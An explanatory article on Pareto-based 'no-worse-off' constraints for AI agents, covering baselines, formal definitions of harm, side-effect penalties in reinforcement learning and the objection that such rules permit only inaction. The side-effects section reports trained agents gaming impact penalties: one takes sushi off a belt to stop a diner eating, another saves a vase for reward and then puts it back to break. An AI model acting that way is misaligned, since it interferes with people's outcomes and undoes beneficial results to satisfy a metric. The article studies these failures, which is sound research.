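# Pareto constraints on AI action and the objection that they settle nothing

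## Pareto comparisons and three rules built on them

A Pareto comparison checks whether each person is better or worse off in one situation than in another. If at least one person is better off in the second situation and no one is worse off, moving there is a Pareto improvement. The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and sociologist, and has become a standard notion of efficiency in welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies by their effects on people's well-being. Philosophers, lawyers, and engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources also use it. A Pareto constraint turns the comparison into a rule, either never to make anyone worse off or to act only when someone gains and no one loses. People have long disputed whether such a rule can guide choices, and some of the dispute comes from confusing several different rules.

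### Improvement, dominance and the frontier

The number $u_i(x)$ represents how well off person $i$ is under option $x$. Option $y$ is a Pareto improvement on $x$ when $u_i(y) \geq u_i(x)$ for every person and $u_j(y) > u_j(x)$ for at least one. If such a $y$ is available, $x$ is Pareto-dominated. An option that no available option dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto frontier.

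Suppose an agent can bring about one of six outcomes for three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo. S is what happens if the agent does nothing.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (do nothing) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | A, B, C |
| A | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 | none |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | none |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 | none |
| D | 12 | 12 | 3 | 27 | none |
| E | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | S, A, B, C |

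The Pareto frontier is A, B, C and D. Moving from E to S is a Pareto improvement (Ana goes from 3 to 4 and nobody loses), but S is not optimal, because A, B and C all improve on it. Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics Cannot Isolate Itself from Political Theory*, makes the general point that an improvement need not lead to an optimal state, because a further improvement may still be possible. A move from a non-optimal state to an optimal one is not always a Pareto improvement either. D is Pareto-optimal and S is not, but Cleo loses a point in the move from S to D.

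Six options make fifteen pairs. The Pareto comparison ranks seven of them and leaves eight unranked, so the ordering is called incomplete. D and E are unranked because Ana is 9 points better off in D than in E and Ben is 8 points better off, but Cleo is 1 point worse off. An unranked pair is different from a tie. A and B are unranked, and they would still be unranked if Ana's figure in A rose from 9 to 10, whereas the extra point would have broken a tie. Albert and Hahnel write in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that mainstream economists saw the Pareto principle as having the great advantage of being uncontroversial and the disadvantage of not amounting to a complete theory of social choice.

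Some writers use a stricter version on which everybody has to gain. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, adopts the axiom that society should prefer one outcome to another if every agent has a strictly lower cost under the first. The stricter version ranks only two of the fifteen pairs, B above S and B above E. It happens to rule out the same two options here, S and E, but A and C no longer count as improvements on S.

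### Why people want such rules

The first attraction of Pareto comparisons is that nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Economists of Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou's generation were willing to do so. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that such weighing involves ethical judgments, and *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes the result: Pareto's requirement of unanimity became the "iron gate" that welfare economics had to pass to be accepted. Marc Fleurbaey's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, gives the same history from the perspective of the "new" welfare economists John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and Tibor Scitovsky, who gave up interpersonal comparisons and found that the Pareto principle was the only foundation left.

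Giving up comparisons between people protects against mistakes about the scale of someone's welfare, as the example shows. Suppose all of Cleo's figures should be ten times larger. Every Pareto comparison would stay the same, because each depends only on whether Cleo does better or worse by her own lights. But D, which had the highest total, would fall to third place with 54, and C would lead with 98. Hall and colleagues work through a practical case, in which a grid operator must cut back the output of people's solar panels without knowing what a lost unit of power costs each of them. The operator cannot trust a sum of those costs, but can still tell that one plan is worse than another if it cuts everyone back further.

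The second attraction is that no one is sacrificed. Choosing D over S means telling Cleo that Ana's and Ben's gains outweigh her loss. An agent that may not leave anyone worse off than under S never has to justify a loss that way. The simplest case is a voluntary trade, such as the example in *Equity and the Pareto Principle* (2023) in which Fred and Roger freely agree to swap two things. Each presumably expects to be better off, and if the swap affects nobody else, it is hard to see who could object.

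The drawback of the Pareto criterion is that it ignores who gains. Both A, which benefits only Ana, and B, which benefits everyone a little, are Pareto improvements on S. An essay at Econlib notes that the criterion favours a change even if the sole beneficiary is a super-billionaire. Markey-Towler proves more generally that if people care only about their own goods and always want more of them, one person can grow richer without limit while everyone else stands still, and each step is a Pareto improvement.

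### Three rules

The no-worse-off rule forbids any action that leaves someone below the baseline, the situation with which the agent compares each outcome. Here the baseline is S, though choosing the baseline is hard. The rule's permitted set, the options it leaves open, is S, A, B and C. It excludes D because Cleo would fall below the baseline, and E because Ana would.

The improvements-only rule allows a departure from the baseline only if it is a Pareto improvement. In this example, the agent may stay at S or move to A, B or C, which are the same options the no-worse-off rule permits. The two rules differ over changes that don't affect anyone's welfare. If we added an option that changed the world but left Ana, Ben and Cleo all at 4, the no-worse-off rule would permit it and the improvements-only rule would forbid it. Only the no-worse-off rule, then, lets an agent pursue a project of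 its own that neither helps nor harms anyone.

A third rule forbids choosing any Pareto-dominated option. It permits A, B, C and D. The rule has no baseline, so it treats S, doing nothing, like the other five options and forbids it because it is dominated. D has by far the largest total, 27, so anyone who wants to maximise total welfare will choose it. The third rule allows that choice, but the no-worse-off rule and the improvements-only rule both forbid it because Cleo would lose one point.

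The two baseline rules compare each option only with S, while the rule against dominated options compares it with every other available option. If A, B and C became unavailable, S would no longer be dominated, and the agent would be permitted to do nothing. If there were an option that gave Ana 6 and left the others at 4, the improvements-only rule would permit it even though A gives Ana 9 without making anyone worse off, so an agent can follow that rule and still forgo most of the possible gain.

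A rule against choosing dominated options has some use, because a system that only minimises inequality can choose one. Hall and colleagues give a two-agent case in which one decision costs the agents 1 and 2 and another costs them 3 and 3. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so a system built to minimise that index would pick the second, which is worse for both agents. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the same system would rate S above A and rate S and B equally.

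All three rules concern what an agent may do. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* examines a more demanding claim, that one ought to do something if and only if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Under the "only if" half, one has a duty to do something only if it is a Pareto improvement. The paper rejects this because a university ought to hire the best-qualified candidate, even though that may leave the other candidates worse off. The "if" half makes every available Pareto improvement a duty. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the agent would have to carry out A, B and C, although it can carry out only one of them. The paper concludes that one can defend at most a prima facie duty, which other considerations can outweigh, and it gives even this duty little importance.

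### Preferences about one's own life and about other people's

The discussion so far assumes that we know what makes a person better off. Economists usually mean that the person gets more of what they prefer. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* objects that people may want things that are bad for them, as when a small child wants to play in a busy street, and uses "better off" to mean what really improves someone's life. It still treats preferences as the best general measure because, it argues, people are usually the best judges of their own interests.

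The distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding preferences has more effect on what the rules permit. Ben's preference for having 5 rather than 4 is self-regarding. Other-regarding preferences can be generous, spiteful or moral. Ben may want Cleo spared, mind that Ana has 9 when he has 4, or disapprove of the way Ana lives. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) cites the economist Amartya Sen's well-known case about the right to read a book that others disapprove of. Reading the book makes those others worse off if their disapproval counts towards welfare, but not if only self-regarding preferences count.

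An extreme case shows how much this matters. Suppose the figures in the table are incomes, and each person cares only about his or her income divided by the group's average. For three people those ratios always add up to three, so no one's ratio can rise unless someone else's falls. No change is ever a Pareto improvement, and every option, including E, is Pareto-optimal. Markey-Towler holds that people really do assess the economy in this relative way. He infers that, in practice, every state of society is Pareto-optimal and the criterion gives policymakers no guidance.

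That goes too far, because someone can care about both relative standing and having more. If all three give any weight to their own level, B remains an improvement on S, because everyone goes from 4 to 5 and no one's relative position changes. Markey-Towler's argument is a problem for A and C, though. If the two people who stay at 4 give any weight to relative standing, they lose out when the third moves to 9.

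The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell identify a person's well-being with that person's ranking of outcomes all things considered, so concern for others and for justice counts toward it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* sets out the reply that any theory that evaluates outcomes by people's well-being must determine both how well each life goes and how to weigh one life against another. Ana's opinion about how much Cleo's welfare should count against Ben's belongs to the second task, and it is odd to record it as a fact about how well Ana's own life is going. The reply is a good one, but it does not show that other people's fortunes never affect someone's life. The figures for Ana, Ben and Cleo follow the narrower reading, so each measures how that person's own life goes. If Ben resents Ana's 9, his figure stays at 4 unless the resentment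 itself makes his life worse.

### The impotence objection

The objection that a Pareto constraint cannot guide choice takes two forms. The first is that the rule permits only inaction, because nearly everything an agent might do leaves somebody worse off than at the baseline. Fleurbaey's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most changes in public policy hurt some groups for the benefit of others, and Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, point out that court cases always have a loser. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* calls the number of real Pareto improvements "vanishingly small" once third parties are counted. The second form is that the rule permits many outcomes and doesn't select among them. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that under models which rule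 out all comparisons between people, every Pareto-efficient outcome is equally desirable. An agent who must settle on one therefore needs a further selection rule, such as choosing the largest total. The objection seems to have no established name, though the title of Calabresi's *The Pointlessness of Pareto* comes close. Both forms can be called "the impotence objection" for short.

Both forms can arise from the same six options. Without A, B and C, the no-worse-off rule and the improvements-only rule leave the agent with only S. With those options included, the agent has three ways to improve on S and no Pareto ground for preferring any of them. The rule against dominated options mostly avoids the first form. With a finite menu, it could confine an agent to doing nothing only if doing nothing dominated every other option, and then nobody would have cause to complain. But the rule is more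 exposed to the second form. The more people's interests conflict, the fewer options improve on the baseline and the more options are undominated. If Ana, Ben and Cleo cared only about relative standing, the improvements-only rule would permit only S, and the rule against dominated options would permit all six.

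## Worse off than what? The choice of baseline

So far the baseline has been S, in which Ana, Ben and Cleo each have 4. That was both what they had before the agent acted and what they would have had if it had done nothing, but these often differ. Suppose Cleo has 4 today but will drop to 3 unless the agent acts. Doing nothing now leads to 4, 4 and 3, while D still gives 12, 12 and 3. D is therefore a Pareto improvement on doing nothing, and with that as the baseline, the no-worse-off rule permits D, which it forbade before.

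"Worse off" therefore has no content until someone specifies a baseline. An agent could compare people's outcomes with what they had before it acted, what they would have had if it had done nothing, what they are entitled to, or the best it could have done for each of them. The table applies the no-worse-off rule with each baseline, assuming that Cleo is entitled to 5 and the others to 4.

| Baseline | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Permitted set |
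|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | 4 | 4 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Agent does nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | do nothing, A, B, C, D |
| Entitlement | 4 | 4 | 5 | B, C |
| Best possible for each | 12 | 12 | 9 | none |

The baseline in the first row forbids doing nothing, because that would let Cleo fall. The baseline in the last row forbids every option, because none gives all three people their best result. It fails as a rule of action whenever people's interests conflict, though it may still help measure how far an agent fell short.

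### A rescuer, a thief and a doctor

A rescuer swims out to a drowning man, tows him halfway to shore and lets go, and the man drowns. Compared with his condition before the rescue, the man is worse off, because he was alive then and is dead now. But he would also be dead if nobody had swum out, and by the same baseline everyone on the beach would then have left him worse off. Compared with what would have happened if the rescuer had done nothing, he is no worse off, unless a second swimmer would have saved him but turned back on seeing the first. If the baseline is what the man was entitled to, the answer depends on what a person takes on by starting a rescue (a lifeguard clearly owes him a completed one). Compared with the best the rescuer could have done, which was to get him to shore, the rescuer left him worse off, and so did any bystander who could swim.

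In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) discuss a robbery in which Alice takes Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have taken them. Bob is worse off than before, but no worse off than if Alice had done nothing, so the inaction baseline lets Alice excuse the theft on the grounds that Eve would have stolen the clubs anyway. If the baseline is what Bob is entitled to, Alice makes him worse off, as we would expect, because the clubs are his. But if Bob had stolen the clubs himself, he would not be entitled to them, and Alice would make him worse off only by the first baseline, or by the fourth if she could have protected him from Eve.

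In the third case, a doctor withholds a treatment that clinical guidelines require, and the patient dies. Richens and colleagues compare her with a bystander who has no duty of care and also does nothing. Under the inaction baseline, neither makes the patient worse off, while under the best-possible baseline both do, if the treatment would have worked and the bystander could have given it. Only the entitlement baseline distinguishes the doctor from the bystander, and it also comes closest to ordinary judgement in the other two cases. But using it requires already knowing what people owe each other, and Pareto comparisons were appealing partly because they seemed to avoid such disputes.

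### The Lockean proviso

The best-known no-worse-off rule in political philosophy concerns property. John Locke held in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick turned this "Lockean proviso" into a ban on claiming an unowned thing if doing so makes people who can no longer use it freely worse off. His baseline is how those people would have fared if the thing had stayed open to all. Someone who fences off the only waterhole in a desert breaks the rule, but a medical researcher who invents a cure and sells it only on his own terms does not, because without him the patients would have had no cure.

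That baseline is low, and Nozick expected a market economy to keep people above it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick considers only one alternative to private ownership. If Ana takes all the land and pays Ben slightly more than he used to gather from it, she satisfies the proviso, even if Ben would have done far better by taking the land himself or by sharing control of it with her.

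David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) extends the proviso from property to dealings between people. Nobody may better their own situation by worsening someone else's, except to avoid worsening their own. Gauthier compares the other person's situation with what they could have expected in the agent's absence. Someone who pushes a man into the water therefore worsens his situation, but a bystander who ignores a drowning man does not, because the man would have been no better off without the bystander. Gauthier uses the rule to fix where bargaining starts, so that no one bargains from gains made by force.

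Nozick thus asks how others would fare if the person took nothing, while Gauthier asks how they would fare if the person weren't there. Suppose Ana and Ben fish the same lake, and Ben would catch twice as much if Ana weren't there. If she fences off half of it, he does no worse than when both fished it freely, but he does worse than he would in her absence. Without his exception, Gauthier would have to forbid her from fishing at all.

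### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition that a machine could apply, and they make the baseline an explicit input. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $\bar a$ a default action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\int P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}\,dy^*.$$

Given what actually happened, the formula computes how likely each outcome $y^*$ would have been under the default action and averages the utility the person lost. The $\max$ discards cases where the default would have been no better.

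The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Survival is the same, but half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived untreated. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so the net gain is 0.3 for both.

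An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues propose that it maximise $U-\lambda h$ instead, where $\lambda$ is the extra weight given to harm. With any positive $\lambda$, the agent prefers treatment 1, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes close to following a no-worse-off rule. Reducing harm can mean giving up little benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar comparison with a default decision, and shows that an AI's behaviour limits which beliefs it could hold about the harm it causes.

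Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility $d$ in place of a default action. An action $x$ with outcome $o$ harms a person if

$$u(o)<d$$

and if doing $x$ rather than some alternative $x'$ caused $o$ rather than an outcome $o'$ with $u(o')>u(o)$. They give no recipe for choosing $d$ and expect people to disagree about it. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where no one expects one. In such cases $d$ works much like an entitlement.

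"Caused" has a technical meaning here, which allows some other facts to be held as they actually were when asking what $x'$ would have led to. In the main example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. His utility is 0.5, against 0 for hitting the stationary car and 1 for no injury, and $d$ is 1. If we hold fixed that the two cars never collided, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. But doing nothing would in reality have led to the collision, so Beckers and colleagues add a category of strict harm, which also requires that the person would really have done at least as well under $x'$. The swerve was not strict harm, unless the car could have alerted Bob and he is right that he would have steered clear. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 0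 if the default is to do nothing, and 0.5 if the default is to alert him and he is right.

The two accounts differ on several cases. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the first formula gives zero harm, because the doctor did so. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a plain mistake. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who asks whether the drug hurt the patient is comparing it with no drug, so the default should be no drug.

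Alice's robbery is also a problem for the basic formula, because Bob would have lost his clubs to Eve anyway. Richens and colleagues handle it with a second version of the formula that counts only some causal paths. This version holds Eve's actual behaviour fixed, and she took nothing, so in its comparison Bob keeps his clubs if Alice leaves him alone. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict from their definition of causation, and object that Richens and colleagues have no principled way to choose which paths to count.

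But holding facts fixed can also wrongly count someone as having done harm. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who stays on the bank while one of his soldiers is drowning, and an enemy marksman shoots the soldier. A rescue attempt would have kept that marksman from firing, but a second marksman would have shot the soldier instead, so the officer could not have saved him. On the causal account, the officer still harmed the soldier, because the account allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second marksman never fired. The harm even counts as strict, since a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off.

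Richens and colleagues give another pair of cases that is harder for everyone to handle. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing \$2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal model, and the same utilities once outcomes are ranked from 0 to 2. Most people will say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, and many will deny it in the second. If both judgements are right, no formula that uses only causes and utilities can produce them. Someone has to choose the baseline and also decide whether the harm that Alice prevented counts in her favour.

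The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) turns the causal account into a numerical measure. Richens and colleagues object that the measure compares an action with the best alternative for each patient. On such a measure treatment 1 is harmful after all, since some patients who die after receiving it would have lived on treatment 2. This is the best-possible baseline again, and it has the same problem that almost any choice among imperfect treatments counts as harming somebody.

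### Side effects and algorithmic recourse

Research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards, ran into the same question from another direction. The aim is an agent that does its task without needless damage, and the comparison is usually between states of the environment, with no direct reference to anyone's welfare. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

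$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ the baseline state, $d$ a measure of the distance between them, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. One such measure is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. With this baseline, the agent is penalized even for changes it did not cause, which gives it a reason to interfere with them. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. Under two of the three distance measures they tried, an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating it.

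The inaction baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had never acted. It avoids this problem, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes its own effects, including good ones. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The same baseline would permit a rescuer to pull a drowning man ashore and then throw him back in, since he would have drowned anyway.

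The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is then penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing its work. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase placed on a belt that breaks two steps later, the method also projects both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more. All the stepwise penalties performed well in both worlds.

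This baseline has faults too. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add the case of an agent that leaves the house to go shopping. When it opens the front door, it is penalised for a vase that the wind will knock over, and it gets no credit for closing the door behind it. They call for a baseline that would discourage putting the vase back on the belt while encouraging closing the door. Researchers still use the stepwise version. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises no action twice and does not penalise inaction, which some trained agents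 end up choosing.

The baseline can also be some policy other than inaction. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but ignores tasks that a baseline policy would have made impossible anyway, which removes the incentive to interfere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a proposal by Kosoy whose baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human. Some proposals for advanced AI start from a lottery that lets one randomly chosen person decide. *Be Considerate* (2021) lowers the agent's reward when its actions reduce what others can expect to gain in future, but does not raise the reward when its actions improve those expectations. The agent's best plan may still include some harm and enough good to cancel it. Such a penalty is therefore weaker than a no-worse-off rule, which forbids the harm whatever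 good accompanies it.

O'Brien and Kim (2021), in *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse*, do impose the strict rule. Algorithmic recourse means telling someone with an unfavourable result from an algorithm what they could change to get a better one. If $h_j$ is the predicted result for person $j$, their constraint is that $h_j(x^{\text{new}})\ge h_j(x^{\text{now}})$ for everyone the system advises, so each person's baseline is their current prediction. O'Brien and Kim applied the constraint to 3,294 one-round games of the prisoner's dilemma from a laboratory experiment. In this game each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Under the constraint, the system gave no advice. Without it, 434 pieces of advice helped the recipient, hurt the other player and lowered the two players' total.

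O'Brien and Kim regard this as preventing harm, and it often is. In their illustration, though, one player stays silent and gets a sentence reduction of 1 year, while the other betrays him and gets 10. If the silent player were advised to betray as well, and did, each would get 3.5. The constraint forbids this advice because it would cut the betrayer's reduction from 10 years to 3.5, so the constraint protects what she gained by betraying him. If the baseline were mutual betrayal, the same advice would leave nobody below it.

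### Prospects and results

Once the baseline is settled, the agent still has to know whether to compare prospects or results. Suppose everyone would have 4 if the agent did nothing, and a gamble would leave Ana and Ben at 4 and give Cleo 9 or 3 with equal chances. Her expected welfare is 6, so a rule about prospects permits the gamble. If she ends up with 3, the agent has broken a rule about results, and it can be sure of keeping that rule only by refusing the gamble. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives an expected harm of 0.5, because it includes the possible loss of one point and ignores the possible gain.

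Treatment 2 raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, so judged by expected welfare it makes nobody worse off. If doctors give it to a thousand people, about a hundred will die who would have lived without it. Researchers could not learn this from an ordinary trial, because they never see the same person both with and without the treatment. Survival rates of 80% and 50% are compatible with anything from 0 to 200 such deaths per thousand. A rule about results therefore depends on a quantity the agent may be unable to measure.

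*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the "harm rate", the share of people who do worse under one action than under an alternative that is worse on average. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, warn that comparing treatments by such shares can produce circular rankings. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A hospital that always used its current treatment as the baseline would approve both changes and leave most patients worse off than with no treatment.

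Pareto improvements cannot form a cycle like this, because if nobody loses at either step, nobody loses over both. The cycle comes from counting how many people gain and ignoring how much they gain. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, and by that measure all three options tie at 3.5 on a six-point scale. For a patient who knows nothing that sets him apart from the others, the average is also his own expected welfare, so using it doesn't sacrifice him for someone else. But once a doctor can tell in advance who will do badly, using the average does sacrifice those patients for others.

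### People who exist only because of the act

All these comparisons assume that the same people exist whatever the agent does. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines what he called the non-identity problem, which arises when they don't. A community that uses up its resources instead of conserving them also changes who meets whom and when they have children. After two or three centuries, nearly everyone alive owes their existence to that choice. Their lives may be worth living but much poorer than the lives other people would have had under conservation. None of them can say that the choice made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived.

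Suppose the agent has two further options, F and G, which both leave Ana, Ben and Cleo at 4. In F, a fourth person, Dee, comes into existence with 1, a life barely worth living. In G, a different person, Eli, comes into existence with 9. The no-worse-off rule permits both if the baseline is inaction. G does not dominate F, whether or not existence can benefit a person. If it can, G is better for Eli but worse for Dee, and if it cannot, G is better for no one. The improvements-only rule permits both if existence can benefit a person and forbids both if it cannot. None of the three rules gives the agent a reason to prefer G.

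The first two baselines have no figure for Dee, and the life she has may be the best the agent could have given her. An entitlement baseline could supply a figure. If the agent owes at least 3 to anyone it brings into existence, F breaks the rule and G does not. The agent would then wrong Dee by giving her the life she has, even though she is glad to have it and could not have had a better one. On the account of Beckers and colleagues, with $d$ set at 3, Dee falls below the default, but the agent has not harmed her because no alternative would have given her a better outcome. An agent that measures harm only by comparison could therefore leave the distant future far poorer than it need be without making anyone who lives in it worse off.

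## When the rule permits nothing but inaction

The agent choosing for Ana, Ben and Cleo had three options that helped someone and hurt nobody. Real choices may offer no such option. Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in 1991 that they never do, and that a strict Pareto test is therefore useless as a general guide to making changes.

### Have people already made the free improvements?

His argument starts from the economist Ronald Coase's observation that deals have "transaction costs". People have to find each other, learn what each wants, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Calabresi counts ignorance and poor reasoning among these costs too. His next premise is that transaction costs limit what a society can achieve, just as technology does. A more efficient engine might make everyone better off, but it isn't an option until somebody builds it, and he thinks the same is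 true of a deal that nobody can yet arrange. His last premise is that people promptly take any available step that no one has a reason to oppose. It follows that society is always on the Pareto frontier or about to reach it. Any further change either leaves somebody worse off or depends on a discovery, and discoveries usually leave somebody worse off too.

The last premise is the doubtful one. People make trades every day that suit both sides, and most of those trades were possible a little earlier. Calabresi answers that the delay is itself a transaction cost. He treats failed bargaining the same way, so if Ana blocks a plan that would help her because she is holding out for a larger share, the plan was not available. No overlooked improvement could then be a counterexample, because whatever kept people from making it would count as a transaction cost that made it unavailable. The premise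 becomes true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how many improvements an agent might find.

The objection is more informative as a claim about what is likely. Where people know their options and can bargain easily, they will have made most of the changes that suit everyone, so most of the remaining changes will be contested. That is an obstacle for a legislator, but it matters less to an agent that has information others lack or can arrange deals more easily than they can. Calabresi would say that such an agent pushes the frontier outward, but a no-worse-off rule permits the act whatever we call it. He accepts that paying people to look for universally desirable changes can be worthwhile, just as paying inventors can.

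Calabresi also infers from someone's objection to a change that someone expects to lose by it. Objectors can be wrong, as he acknowledges, and he uses "worse off" so broadly that it includes anyone who merely disapproves of the change. The figures for Ana, Ben and Cleo rest on a narrower reading, under which disapproval alone does not make someone worse off. His argument therefore shows that unanimous consent is rare, but not that every change leaves someone with a worse life.

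### Large numbers of people

A plan that looks good for everyone can still go wrong for someone. If each of $n$ people independently has a chance $p$ of ending up worse off, the chance that no one does is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the chance of hurting no one is about 90% for 100 people, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Each person's risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million for a plan that affects a million people to have even a 50% chance of hurting none of them. Relaxing the rule slightly doesn't help much. An agent that needed to be only 99% sure of hurting no one in a group of 10,000 would still have to keep each person's risk to about one in a million.

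This result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that the only danger is that a whole batch of vaccine has spoiled, so that either everyone loses or nobody does. Then the chance that no one loses is 99.9% however many people receive it. Giving the vaccine is therefore more likely to satisfy a rule against leaving anyone worse off when the risk is shared, even though the expected number of losers is $np$ either way, or ten people in a group of 10,000.

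### The paralysis argument

An act also keeps having effects long after the agent has lost track of them. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) conclude from this that people who accept ordinary moral constraints on doing harm ought to do as little as possible. They find that conclusion absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the constraints.

Their factual premise is that almost anything we do may change who will be born. Driving to the supermarket delays other drivers by moments, which can alter when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child will grow up, drive, and have children too. Some of these people will cause road accidents that kill someone who would otherwise have lived, and some will save someone who would otherwise have died. The original driver has no more reason to expect the harms than the benefits.

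The moral premises are that reasons against doing harm are stronger than both reasons against allowing an equal harm and reasons to confer an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen add that reasons to do good oneself are not similarly stronger than reasons to let it happen. For example, if you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for somebody who will save five, you should leave it.

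A simplified calculation shows how these premises combine. Suppose that the trip will eventually cause $N$ deaths and prevent $N$ others, and that a death you cause counts $k$ times as much as one you prevent, with $k>1$. The unforeseen effects of the trip then come to

$$N-kN=-(k-1)N.$$

If you stay at home, different people die and different people survive, but you merely allow these outcomes, so the deaths and survivals cancel out. With $k=2$ and $N=100$, the equivalent of a hundred lives counts against the trip, and getting a carton of milk cannot outweigh that. Even rescuing a child may not be justified, because everything the child later does will add to $N$. MacAskill and Mogensen compare going out to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for \$1, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills somebody.

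A strict no-worse-off rule faces a more serious problem than constraints that only give harm extra weight. If the rule applies to results, it forbids the trip if even one death results, however many people the trip saves.

The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects no conscientious person could foresee are generally irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that he needs some account of "foreseeable", and that a fixed cut-off in probability is inadequate. If a button's chance of killing one person were just below the cut-off, and we learned that it might kill a million people instead, we should reconsider pressing it. A cut-off that depends on the size of the harm is plausible, but it is close to weighing harms by their probability, which MacAskill and Mogensen already do in their argument.

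Another reply is that the driver does not do the harm, because it results from other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator clearly shares in the killing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that we blame the arms dealer without blaming every supply chain that made a murder possible, and that a schoolteacher does not cause the births of her pupils' children. This seems right about ordinary blame, since the arms dealer knows what the weapons are for and the driver has no idea whom the trip will affect. But this reply doesn't help a no-worse-off rule that only compares outcomes with a baseline. The rule would also need an account of which effects belong to the agent.

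The non-identity problem removes only some of the complaints against the trip. It rules out complaints from people who owe their existence to the trip, since they cannot say it left them worse off. But many of the people they run over would have existed anyway, and so can still complain that the trip made them worse off. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the trip affects owes their existence to it.

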